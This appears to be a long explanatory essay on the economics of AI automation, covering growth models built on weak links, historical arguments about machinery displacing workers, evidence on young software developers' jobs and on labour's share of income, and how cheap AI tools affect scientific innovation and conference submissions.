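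How much a weak link matters depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists call this the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, every task is needed in a fixed proportion, and when it is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for any shortage of another. If AI became infinitely good at tasks that account for a share *S* of the economy's costs, output would rise by a factor of

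(1 / (1 − S))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, and cognitive work that someone could do remotely accounts for perhaps a third.

| σ | Gain from infinitely productive software | Gain from infinitely productive cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |
| 1 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. With that value, an AI system that did all the world's programming instantly and for free would make the economy less than 1% larger.

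In one simulation, automation continues as it has in American business since 1950, and growth in income per person rises from 2% to just 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed at 2%. In a second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth starts at 4.2% and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

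The two simulations have the same feedback loop at different strengths. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength in a number, Φ, and growth explodes when Φ is above 1. Φ is about 2.06 in the computer scenario and 0.95 in the conservative one. With a population that grows by 1% a year, long-run growth at 0.95 is 0.95 × 1% / (1 − 0.95), or 19% a year. Even the conservative scenario therefore leads to very fast growth eventually, but too late for anyone working today to see it. The exact rate means little because small changes in Φ have a large effect on it, and a Φ of 0.9 would give 9%.

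The economist Daron Acemoglu uses a simpler method and gets a small effect. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI cut the cost of 5% of tasks by 15%, productivity would rise by 0.75%, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year over ten years. Jones and Tonetti also describe his 2024 estimate as less than 0.1 points a year. They report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 points a year, which would raise a 2% growth rate to 2.7%.

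William Nordhaus, another Nobel laureate, searched economic statistics for signs that explosive growth was approaching, such as accelerating productivity and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. According to Sytsma, he concluded in 2021 that explosive growth was not imminent but remained possible in the longer term.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on adoption. They argue that people take up new technologies only as fast as organisations, laws and habits can change, however fast the technology improves. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners rearranged the buildings and the work around it. On this view, a model that can do a job in a test may still take decades to change how companies do it, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

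Weak links limit what AI can add even if everyone uses it, and slow adoption delays that gain. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the risks may not be delayed in the same way. Faster growth requires almost all the weak links to disappear, but someone who misuses a powerful AI system may need to break only one link to do a lot of damage.

### How well does the case hold up?

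The static gains are small, such as 19% if AI did all cognitive work for free, partly because Jones and Tonetti simplify their example by assuming that the people and equipment AI replaces would stay idle. If all those people and that equipment could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the gain would be nearly 80%. Programmers can't quickly become good electricians, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 19%.

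Acemoglu's method has a similar limit. It adds up savings on tasks that people already do, so it captures little of the effect of new products or faster research. Trammell and Korinek point out that many economic studies of AI focus on production, partly because economists understand it better, although research jobs are among the most exposed to language models. The omission matters less over ten years than over thirty, because discoveries take time to reach the market.

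*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces most of the disagreement to how long the weak links will last. Jones and Tonetti base their scenarios on how fast firms automated tasks in the past, but earlier machines could each do only a few kinds of work. A system that could do anything a remote worker does would remove many weak links at once. For this reason, *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. This is one blogger's forecast, and it requires physical work to change almost as fast as software.

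People have always found new work when machines took over the old, which is one reason to expect weak links to persist. But Trammell and Korinek argue that humans have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and that machines matching all of those abilities could do the new tasks too.

Jones and Tonetti accept much of this. In their model, growth explodes once the last weak links disappear, so they disagree with Davidson and colleagues mainly about timing. Their results also vary between drafts. The March 2026 draft has growth of nearly 10% by 2040 in the fastest scenario, while Bayesian Investor, writing in July, cited 13% from another version. Economists are also not united against AI optimists. In July 2026, more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI.

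The case for modest growth is strongest for the next decade, because it requires only that some important physical or social tasks stay slow for that long. Extending it to 2075 requires the much stronger assumption that automation will keep roughly its historical pace for half a century. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which reviews Jones's work, takes the more cautious position in its title. It also points out that AI could help researchers make progress against diseases such as cancer. Longer, healthier lives would be a large benefit, but GDP would capture only part of it.

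### What US data show so far

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November. That is close to the 4.2% at which Jones and Tonetti's computer scenario begins, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Output rose by about 1.1% in those three months, and growth often jumps for a single quarter. Their figure is also for income per person, which rises more slowly than total output when the population is growing.

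Part of the growth came from spending on the AI boom itself. Building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not its AI systems ever make anyone more productive. Strong investment shows that companies expect a great deal from AI. It would appear early in an economy that was starting to accumulate machines faster, but it would also appear if the companies' expectations were wrong.

Output per hour is a better test, since it should rise if AI lets people produce more in the same time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year before. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the previous two years, even though METR had just estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. So far, faster progress in AI has not visibly sped up productivity growth.

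That is evidence against the idea that the whole economy is already improving like the computer industry, but it can't distinguish between the slower forecasts. An extra 0.1 percentage points of growth a year would be too small to detect amid ordinary revisions to the statistics, and even an extra 0.7 points would take years to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) reports that, after several years of stronger figures, its model still gave only about a 40% probability that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth.

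## What happens to workers when machines make the tools?

If AI builds the machines, workers who lose their jobs to machines can expect almost no new jobs building them. Economists once reassured workers with the prospect of such jobs, but the argument was weak even when people built every machine. Better reasons to expect new work are mainly that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things and that new kinds of jobs keep appearing. But these help workers on average and over decades, and they depend on some work remaining that machines can't do more cheaply than people.

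### Jobs building the machines

In a chapter he added to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* in 1821, the economist David Ricardo explained why he had changed his mind about machinery. He had believed that machines were good for every class, but now thought they could do workers serious harm.

In his example, a capitalist spends £13,000 a year on wages, and the workers produce food and other necessities worth £15,000, leaving a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half the workers build a machine instead, and ends the year with a machine worth £7,500 and necessities worth £7,500. After taking the usual £2,000, the capitalist has £5,500 left for wages, enough to employ 42% as many people as before. Building the machine provided work for only a year. The capitalist still makes the same profit and so has no reason to object.

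Ricardo still opposed discouraging machinery. He thought inventions arrive gradually, that their owners would save and invest more, and that hiring would eventually recover. If a country rejected machines, he argued, its capital would go abroad and employ nobody at home. He wrote that a machine at least creates some demand for labour, because "it cannot be made but with the contribution of their labour". AI toolmaking puts in doubt the assumption that making machines requires human workers.

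In *The Theory of Compensation as Regards the Workpeople Displaced by Machinery*, a section of *Capital*, Marx disputed the argument that building machines creates enough work to make up for the jobs they displace, even when people build them. He imagined a carpet factory that replaces 50 workers, each earning £30 a year, with machinery costing £1,500. That price equals the 50 workers' wages for a year, but it also covers the machine-maker's materials and profit, so it can't pay for 50 mechanics at the same wage. If half the price goes on wages and the machinery lasts ten years, building it employs 25 mechanics for one year, or an average of 2.5 over its life, while 50 carpet-makers have lost their jobs. Marx noted that keeping the mechanics busy requires one carpet manufacturer after another to replace workers with machines. He added that machines were already taking over machine-making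 too.

Few economists make the argument today, according to Marco Vivarelli's survey *Innovation and Employment* (2007). In *New Technologies and Employment* (2025), Vivarelli and Arenas Díaz add that firms usually buy new machines to replace old ones, in which case the machine industry may need no extra staff. They doubt that AI companies' hiring of data scientists could make up for the jobs that robots take in factories.

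AI toolmaking makes Marx's objection much stronger. When coding agents write the software that replaces a clerk, the clerk can't expect to find work writing it. People still have to build chips, data centres and power lines, but much of the construction work ends when each project is finished.

### Other sources of new work

Vivarelli lists six ways an economy might make up for jobs lost to machines. Not all six depend on people making the machines.

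| Source of new work | Why it might create jobs | If AI builds the machines |
|---|---|---|
| New machines | People build them | Mostly fails |
| Lower prices | Customers buy more, or spend what they save on other things | Survives, and may get stronger |
| New investment | Firms invest their extra profits | Weaker, because more of the money buys machines that few people build |
| Lower wages | Hiring people becomes cheaper | Survives, at the workers' expense |
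| Higher incomes | Workers who share in the gains spend more | Depends on workers' bargaining power |
| New products | New industries need staff | Survives while those industries need people |

Lower prices matter most in the short run. Suppose a machine lets one person do the work of two and the price of the product halves. Employment in that industry stays the same only if customers buy twice as much. If they don't, they still have money left over, and spending it creates jobs in other industries. But Vivarelli notes that the workers who lost their jobs now spend less, and that a firm with few competitors can keep the savings instead of cutting its price. Weak competition could be a particular problem with AI, since a handful of companies make the best models.

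Marx accepted that cheaper products can create jobs, but his best example shows how temporary those jobs can be. Automating one step of production made the next step more valuable until that was automated too. Spinning machines made yarn so cheap and plentiful that hand-loom weavers had full-time work and higher earnings. People joined the trade until there were 800,000 weavers, and then the power loom ruined them.

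He was less impressed by new industries. Gasworks, telegraphs, photography, steam navigation and railways together employed 94,145 people in England and Wales in 1861. That was little more than 1% of his estimate of the working population, while domestic service employed about 15%. The count came too early to show how many jobs these industries would eventually create, but it shows that workers may wait a long time for them.

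Statistical evidence on earlier technology is fairly reassuring. *Technology and jobs* (2022) reviewed 127 studies of industrialised countries and concluded that the net effect on labour was more positive than negative. An earlier study by Vivarelli found that lower prices offset more job losses than any other mechanism in both Italy and the United States between 1960 and 1988, but that in Italy all the mechanisms together did not fully offset the losses.

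Studies of single firms tend to make automation look better for jobs than it is, because a firm that automates can grow by taking customers from its rivals. In French manufacturing in the late 1980s, firms that improved their production methods added jobs, but their industries as a whole lost them. Someone who sees an AI-heavy company hiring could likewise wrongly conclude that AI creates jobs overall.

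### Displacement and reinstatement

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo combine several of these effects in one model, which treats production as a list of tasks. They call it displacement when machines take over tasks that people did, and reinstatement when new tasks appear for people.

Suppose the economy has 100 equally valuable tasks and people do 60 of them, so workers receive 60% of all income. If machines take over six of those tasks, the workers' share falls to 54%. Workers earn more in total if the change makes the economy over 11% more productive, because 54% of 111 is about the same as 60% of 100. With a smaller gain, they earn less. Acemoglu and Restrepo call a technology "so-so" if it is just good enough to replace people but raises productivity very little.

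New tasks can restore the workers' share, but six won't be enough if they add to the old tasks instead of replacing them. People would then do 60 of 106 tasks, or 57%. Getting back to 60% would take 15 new tasks.

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated both effects for the United States:

| Period | Effect of displacement on demand for labour, per year | Effect of reinstatement, per year |
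|---|---|---|
| 1947–1987 | −0.48% | +0.47% |
| 1987–2017 | −0.70% | +0.35% |

The two effects almost cancelled out for forty years. The later gap of 0.35% a year adds up to about 10% over three decades, though growing output raised demand for labour at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo inferred these effects indirectly, from changes in labour's share of income within industries, so some of what they count as displacement might have another cause, such as firms gaining more power over prices.

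Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence that new work appears. In *New Frontiers*, they built a database of new job titles covering eight decades and linked it to US census records. They found that about 60% of Americans with jobs in 2018 did kinds of work that hadn't existed in 1940, such as servicing wind turbines. New work appeared in occupations where inventions made the output more useful or demand for it grew, and appeared more slowly where inventions automated the tasks. Before 1980, many of the new jobs were in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since then, most have been in well-paid professions, with a second group in low-paid services.

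A new job title may describe an old task, so 60% probably overstates how much the work itself changed. The change also took 78 years, which at a steady pace means about 1.2% of employment moved into new kinds of work each year. If AI took over 5% of people's work each year, new work would have to appear roughly four times as fast as it did after 1940 to keep up.

New tasks help workers only if AI can't do them. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025), in *Transformative AI and Firms*, suggest that companies could use very capable AI to devise new tasks for people, which is normally part of a manager's job. They leave open how much work this would create.

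### When do cheaper machines raise wages?

Caselli and Manning (2017), in *Robot Arithmetic*, take a different approach and ask what would have to be true for new technology to raise the average wage. In their model it does so, whatever the technology is, under four conditions:

- Doubling every input doubles output.
- Markets are competitive.
- The interest rate stays the same.
- Investment goods, such as machines, don't become more expensive relative to consumer goods.

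The reasoning is that better technology gets more output from the same inputs, so somebody must gain. Owners of new machines earn only enough to cover their cost, and owners of existing machines can't gain if new ones are no more expensive. The gain must therefore go to workers, because labour is the one input that nobody can produce more of.

Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) points out that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of both AI and economics, had published a simpler version in 1965. Suppose that making one unit of a good takes *a* units of labour and *b* units of capital. If the good sells for 1, competition makes its costs add up to that price:

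w · a + (1 + r) · b = 1

Here *w* is the wage and *r* is the interest rate. The next table shows the wage that follows from different technologies.

| Technology | Labour (*a*) | Capital (*b*) | Interest rate (*r*) | Wage (*w*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.90 |
| Needs less labour | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10% | 1.13 |
| Needs less capital | 0.50 | 0.40 | 10% | 1.12 |
| Needs less labour but more capital | 0.40 | 0.55 | 10% | 0.99 |
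| The same, after interest rates rise | 0.40 | 0.55 | 20% | 0.85 |

Even a technology that replaces labour with capital raises wages if the interest rate stays at 10%. In the last row, firms want so much capital that the rate doubles, and workers end up worse off than before.

Using machines to replace the workers who build them doesn't violate these conditions, and it helps to meet the one on prices by making machines cheaper. Workers gain from cheaper goods, so they can benefit without finding jobs building machines. This is the strongest reply to the fear that automating toolmaking must make workers poorer.

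The result concerns the average wage, though. Caselli and Manning accept that most workers could lose and that some might find no work at any wage. Everyone gains if people can move freely between occupations. As evidence that they can, Manning notes in *The Labour Market Impact of New Technology* that employment in US occupations changed enormously between 1980 and 2012 while their relative wages changed little. But that is partly because young people stop entering shrinking occupations, which doesn't help a 55-year-old machinist. The model also compares one settled state of the economy with another and leaves out the years in between.

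AI could break the conditions in other ways. In a comment on Digitopoly's article, the economist Benjamin Moll wrote that he and two colleagues had overturned the result by assuming a limited supply of capital. That assumption may be realistic during a rush to build data centres, and Chatterji and colleagues expect the cost of capital to rise rapidly if very capable AI needs a lot of it. Wages could also fall if AI companies gained enough market power to raise their profit margins.

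The most serious exception is a machine that can do everything a person can, because labour would then no longer be the scarce input. Caselli and Manning write that in the long run wages would fall to zero, but so would prices, giving "total abundance". They don't explain how people would live until then. If something else stayed scarce, such as a rare metal used in robots, its owners could receive the gains instead.

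Restrepo reaches a less extreme conclusion for an economy with such machines. According to *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, he finds that wages may approach the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, while labour's share of income approaches zero. For example, if computing that could replace a worker cost $50,000 a year, employers would have little reason to pay the worker more. If that cost halved every year, it would be under $1,600 after five years. Falling prices would offset some of the lost pay, but land and other scarce things might not get cheaper.

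### Computer-controlled machine tools

Computer numerical control (CNC) is a good precedent for automating the work of people who make parts for machines. American factories began to adopt it in the 1970s. With CNC, a program moves a lathe or drill that a skilled operator used to guide by hand. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) studies its effects between 1970 and 2010.

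They couldn't simply compare factories that bought the new tools with factories that didn't, because successful firms may buy more of everything. Instead they measured each industry's exposure in two steps:

1. A survey from 1958, before CNC spread, gave the mix of tools in each metal industry. Makers of precision mechanisms relied heavily on lathes, for example, and aircraft makers on boring machines.
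2. Export records from Japan, Germany and Italy showed how quickly each type of tool became computerised. Using foreign records made it less likely that the measure simply reflected what American factories wanted to buy.

By 1990, CNC tools made up to 40% of the value of tools in highly exposed industries such as aircraft, and about 25% in car-making. Boustan and her colleagues could therefore compare cities that depended equally on heavy industry but differed in exposure, such as Seattle and Detroit.

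Industries more exposed to the tools invested more and produced more per worker, but they cut jobs, particularly on the factory floor. Demand fell for workers with no more than a high-school education and rose for university graduates. Labour's share of income in these industries fell. The job losses were among non-union workers, either because unionised firms adopted the tools more slowly or because they cut staff more gradually.

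Many people found other work. For men, new jobs in other manufacturing and in trade fully offset the decline in metalworking, and women's total employment rose. Some workers went back to college, and colleges added courses on the new technology. CNC's effect on jobs was between those of factory electrification, which increased total employment, and industrial robots, which reduced it in the United States.

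The conclusion about total employment is less secure than the rest. *Automation After the Assembly Line*, the 2022 draft, reported that total employment rose, but that result is absent from the 2024 revision. The findings of higher productivity and fewer jobs for less educated workers appear in both versions.

The study also shows that workers may be unable to move into building machines because those jobs are in another country. By 1981, Japanese firms supplied more than 60% of the world market for CNC lathes and American firms only 10%. Even when people built the machines, a machinist in Ohio couldn't easily take a job that CNC had created in Japan. Countries that import most of their AI could have the same problem.

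Whether workers found other jobs depended on the limits of the technology. CNC spread to wood and plastics decades later than to metal, so a metalworker could move to a furniture factory. But a software developer who moves to accounting or technical writing may find the same AI models already in use there. Physical jobs would be safer but would require more retraining.

### Software developers

The number of programmers grew after compilers made programs cheaper to produce, but AI coding is less certain to have the same effect because it also does some of the design.

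The best-known evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. By July 2025, employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20% below its peak in late 2022, while employment of older developers had held steady or grown. Across the occupations most exposed to AI, young workers' employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work, a figure revised to 16% in November 2025.

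These relative figures compare jobs within the same firm in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze that affects exposed and unexposed jobs alike would not change them. The declines were also concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. Both facts make AI a more plausible cause.

Critics have focused on the timing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising and technology companies had just ended a hiring boom. A tax change that year made American software development more expensive by requiring companies to spread the deductions for it over several years. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and colleagues, found that conditions in exposed occupations began to worsen in early 2022. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or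 hours in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, by the end of 2024.

Brynjolfsson and his colleagues tested some of these explanations by leaving out first technology firms and then computing jobs, and the pattern remained. This makes the tax change and the end of the technology boom less convincing as a full explanation. Still, the models of 2023 could do only a small part of a junior developer's job, so they are unlikely to have caused most of the early decline. AI is a more plausible cause of declines since 2025, when coding agents became much more capable.

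Evidence from 2026 also suggests that the difficulty is getting a first job. Anthropic's economists reported in March that unemployment had not clearly risen among workers in the most exposed occupations, but that people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start jobs in them. The drop in hiring was barely statistically significant. A hiring slowdown hurts people who don't yet have jobs, so it wouldn't show up in layoff figures.

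In February, the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas reported that employment in computer systems design had fallen by about 5% since late 2022, while average weekly pay there had risen by 16.7%, compared with 7.5% nationally. This is consistent with AI replacing beginners and making experienced workers more productive. But some of the rise is automatic, because average pay goes up when a firm employs fewer juniors. If a firm with 80 senior developers on $150,000 and 20 juniors on $80,000 lost five juniors, its staff would shrink by 5% and its average pay would rise by about 2%. This effect explains only a small part of the gap with national pay growth, so experienced workers' pay probably did rise.

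The number of developers companies need depends on how much more productive developers become and how much more software people want. METR repeated its experiment on programmers with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that those from the original study took 18% less time with AI, though the true figure could be anywhere from 38% less to 9% more. METR thinks the estimate probably understates the time saved, because many programmers declined to do certain tasks without AI. If 18% is right, demand for software would have to grow 22% to keep every developer busy. If each developer produced eight times as much, as Anthropic's code counts superficially suggest, demand would have to grow eightfold.

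Chatterji and colleagues argue more generally that tools that help workers can expand employment if demand responds strongly to lower prices, or let one worker replace several if it doesn't. Companies have long wanted more software than they could afford, which favours developers for now. But developers could be in a similar position to the hand-loom weavers. While AI writes code faster than people can specify and review it, people who can do that work become more valuable, but only until AI can do it well too.

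US students are already turning away from computer science. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. The field lost 18% of its undergraduates over two years, which implies a fall of about 7% in the first year, so the decline has accelerated. Graduate programmes lost 27% of their students over the same two years, but visa policy may explain part of that because many of those students come from abroad.

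These figures reflect students' expectations, which may be shaped by headlines about AI as much as by actual job prospects. Computing enrolment also fell for several years after the dot-com crash of 2000, then recovered and reached new highs. In Caselli and Manning's terms, an occupation can shrink without its wages collapsing because students choose other subjects. But today's first-year students will graduate around 2030. If demand for developers has grown by then, companies will have too few, and those that stopped hiring juniors will also be short of experienced staff.

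### Labour's share of income

*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, December 2026) reports that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

Workers' total pay can grow even as their share of income falls. If employees receive half of all income, and their pay grows by 4% in a year when total income grows by 5%, their share drops to 49.5%. The decline began long before AI could write software. The share fell by about four percentage points between 2000 and the early 2010s, and economists have blamed factory automation, competition from imports, weaker unions and the growing dominance of a few large firms.

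The number of jobs lost so far also looks too small to explain much of the recent fall in labour's share of income. The United States has roughly 1.7 million software developers. If each costs an employer $180,000 a year including benefits, together they receive about $300 billion, slightly less than 1% of the annual national income of about $33 trillion. If they all lost their jobs and company owners kept all the money, labour's share would fall by less than one percentage point. Losing a fifth of the youngest developers, who are few and paid less than the rest, would lower it by a few hundredths of a point at most. If AI had also replaced people in many other occupations, output per hour would probably have risen faster than the 2.1% recorded over the past year.

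AI could have lowered labour's share of income more through the investment boom. Chip designers and cloud companies have earned large profits with relatively few employees. Gross domestic income also includes the wear and tear on equipment, and AI chips lose their value quickly. A company that replaces its chips every few years therefore needs more income to cover their cost, which reduces labour's share even if no worker has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Comparing labour's share before and after subtracting wear and tear would show how much of the decline wear and tear explains.

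## What happens to innovation when tools become cheap to make?

When tools become cheap to make, people make many more of them, but useful innovation seems to grow much less. In science and software, AI has so far coincided with a large increase in papers, code and apps, but a much smaller increase in what people use. Somebody still has to work out which tools are worth having and check that they work. AI could have a larger effect in the long run if it changes how people invent.

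### Inventing a way to invent

In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches called hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing". Hybrid corn was not a single variety but a way of breeding new varieties for many different places. Breeders worked in three steps:

1. They fertilised corn plants with their own pollen for several generations, which gave them uniform but weak inbred lines.
2. They crossed the inbred lines in pairs. The offspring were often far more vigorous than either parent.
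3. They crossed two of these hybrids with each other to produce seed for farmers. The weak inbred plants yielded too little seed to sell cheaply, but their hybrid offspring yielded plenty.

The method still needed a lot of local work. Farmers in parts of Iowa increased the share of their corn land planted with hybrids from under 10% to over 90% in about four years, while farmers in Alabama waited much longer for hybrids suited to their conditions.

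*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2019) argues that deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, is both a method of invention and a general-purpose technology. Few inventions have been both. The genetically engineered OncoMouse, for example, changed how scientists study disease but has no use in aircraft design. Optical lenses, by contrast, had a direct use in spectacles and then, in microscopes and telescopes, gave scientists new fields to study.

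The chapter predates language models that could write much useful software. Its main example is Atomwise, a start-up whose neural network predicted which molecules might work as drugs. At the time, no such drug had reached the market. Coding agents strengthen the argument, because researchers can now use AI to build research tools as well as to make predictions.

Cockburn and colleagues also explain why companies may invest too little in research tools. Most of a tool's value appears years later, in other people's products, and the toolmaker may get little of it. Corn breeders largely escaped this problem because hybrid corn loses vigour when farmers replant its seed, so they bought new seed every year. AI companies can charge for each use of a model, but they don't automatically get a share of what customers invent with it.

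### Ideas as combinations

A breeder with 100 inbred lines can cross them in 4,950 pairs, and can combine those pairs into 11,763,675 double crosses. Testing each double cross takes land and a growing season. Breeders couldn't test them all, so in the 1930s they learned to predict how a double cross would perform from the yields of simpler crosses.

*Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, models economic growth as the result of combining existing ideas. In the model, every new idea combines two old ones, so the number of possible ideas grows much faster than the number of existing ones. Growth is limited by the effort needed to develop the combinations and find out which are any good.

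As a simple example of what happens when less of that effort is needed, suppose a society starts with 100 ideas, one pair in a hundred gives a useful new idea, and nobody tests the same pair twice.

| End of year | Ideas, with 5,000 tests a year | Ideas, with 50,000 tests a year | Ideas, with unlimited tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 200 | 212 | 212 |
| 3 | 250 | 324 | 324 |
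| 4 | 300 | 624 | 624 |
| 5 | 350 | 1,124 | 2,044 |
| 6 | 400 | 1,624 | about 21,000 |

Making tests ten times cheaper changes almost nothing for two years, because there aren't yet enough untested pairs. New ideas then surge until testing becomes the limit again, after which the society gets 500 new ideas a year instead of 50. In Weitzman's full model, a richer economy can also afford more testing. Growth then settles at a steady rate that depends on how much people invest in developing ideas and what that work costs.

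If AI made testing cheaper, growth in this model would be faster, but it would not be infinitely fast unless testing were free. If researchers try the best combinations first, the share of useful ones among those left might fall, which is one way ideas could get harder to find.

*AI in Science* (2026), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, similarly treats AI as a better way of searching through combinations. The expected benefits differ between fields because biology has a great deal of data to search, while physics has few unexplained anomalies to work from. They also differ between stages of research, and so far AI has been more useful for designing things than for coming up with questions.

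Research involves several kinds of testing, and AI speeds up only some of them. A program may screen a million molecules overnight, but a clinical trial still takes years. Better screening can still help. If the share of drug candidates that pass their trials rose from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs.

### Why simple tools have to come first

W. Brian Arthur and Wolfgang Polak found a different limit in *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model* (2006). Their program started with one basic electronic component, a logic gate, and tried to build circuits for a list of "needs", from simple logic to adding long binary numbers. At each step it wired a few components together at random. If the result met a need for the first time, or better than before, the program stored it as a new component for later circuits.

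In runs of 250,000 steps, Arthur and Polak's program sometimes evolved a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Pure luck can't explain this, because a circuit with that many inputs and outputs could behave in about 10¹⁷⁷⁵⁵⁴ ways, and only one of them is correct addition. The program succeeded by first finding simpler useful circuits, such as ones that add single digits, and building on them. When Arthur and Polak removed simpler needs from the list that circuits could meet, the complex circuits that depended on them did not appear.

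If this is a good guide to technology, faster testing is not enough. Inventors also need a series of smaller problems worth solving, and they need to keep the solutions. Even a million times as many random attempts would have no realistic chance of finding the adder directly.

Unlike the simulation, which combined parts at random, AI systems have learned many existing designs and can sometimes skip several steps by reasoning, so they may depend less on having every simple tool first. The simulation also had a list of needs that two people had written. Outside a simulation, somebody has to notice the needs, and AI's critics and enthusiasts disagree about how many people do.

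### More papers on fewer topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (2026), examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers had used AI, and checked its decisions against those of experts. The model identified 310,957 papers that had used AI, 0.75% of the total.

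Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Those who began as junior researchers also led their first project 1.37 years sooner. However, their teams were smaller, averaging two junior scientists instead of almost three.

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another model to turn each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took equal samples of AI and non-AI papers, found the centre of each sample, and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper. This distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The narrowing appeared in over 70% of more than 200 subfields and seemed related to the availability of data, since scientists used AI most where data was plentiful.

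Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers seemed to gather around a few popular results without building on one another's work. In Arthur and Polak's terms, that would mean fewer new components for others to use.

The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't show that science as a whole has shrunk. AI papers may also lie closer together partly because their abstracts share phrases such as "neural network", even when their subjects differ. Nor are AI papers dead ends, since the follow-up work to each one covered slightly more ground than the follow-up work to a non-AI paper.

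The career advantages are also hard to interpret, because ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories may adopt AI sooner and would have published more anyway. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish the cause. Most of the papers also used older AI methods that classify data or find patterns in it. The results for language models point the same way, but they are preliminary and cover little of the period in which agents could carry out research.

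In May 2025 MIT disowned a much-cited paper on AI and invention, stating that it had no confidence in the data or in the truth of the research. The paper, by an MIT doctoral student, had reported in late 2024 that a large company gave an AI tool to its 1,018 materials scientists in random order, and that those with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Many people took this as proof that AI speeds up invention. The discredited study is not evidence either way, so whether AI helps materials scientists remains an open question.

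### When papers outnumber readers

Theoretical computer science gives a more recent picture. Its researchers work mainly with proofs, which AI has become very good at. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the field's leading conferences, received about 800 submissions a year in 2025 and 2026. The day after the 2027 deadline, STOC's public list had 1,665 submissions.

The organisers had expected growth. In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, they noted that submissions to two other theory conferences had risen by 50% and 66% in a year, and that submissions to ICLR, a large AI conference, had gone from 20,000 to 60,000. They limited each author to five submissions, published every paper with its authors' names, and required a video of an author explaining the work. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without a video by 16 November counts as withdrawn, so the final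 number may be lower than 1,665.

The committee expects AI to produce many mediocre papers, but it also complains that AI makes it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, likewise observes that work done almost entirely by AI, and good enough for a major conference, is becoming more common. Some of the extra papers are therefore probably real advances.

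But people still have to read them. STOC's committee has 99 members. If each paper needed three reviews and the members wrote them all, each member would write about 24 reviews for 800 papers and about 50 for 1,665. In practice, they get help from outside reviewers, and the new rules let everyone use AI. This is close to what Weitzman's model predicts when proposing ideas becomes easier but evaluating them doesn't.

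An author who doesn't understand a result is also unlikely to know what to try next. That would matter less if AI systems could both find the result and build on it, but conferences are partly for people to learn from each other. The videos are a reasonable but somewhat unfair test of understanding. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow worries that the videos will hurt non-native English speakers. His concern has some basis, since the instructions let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

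### Will everyone make their own tools?

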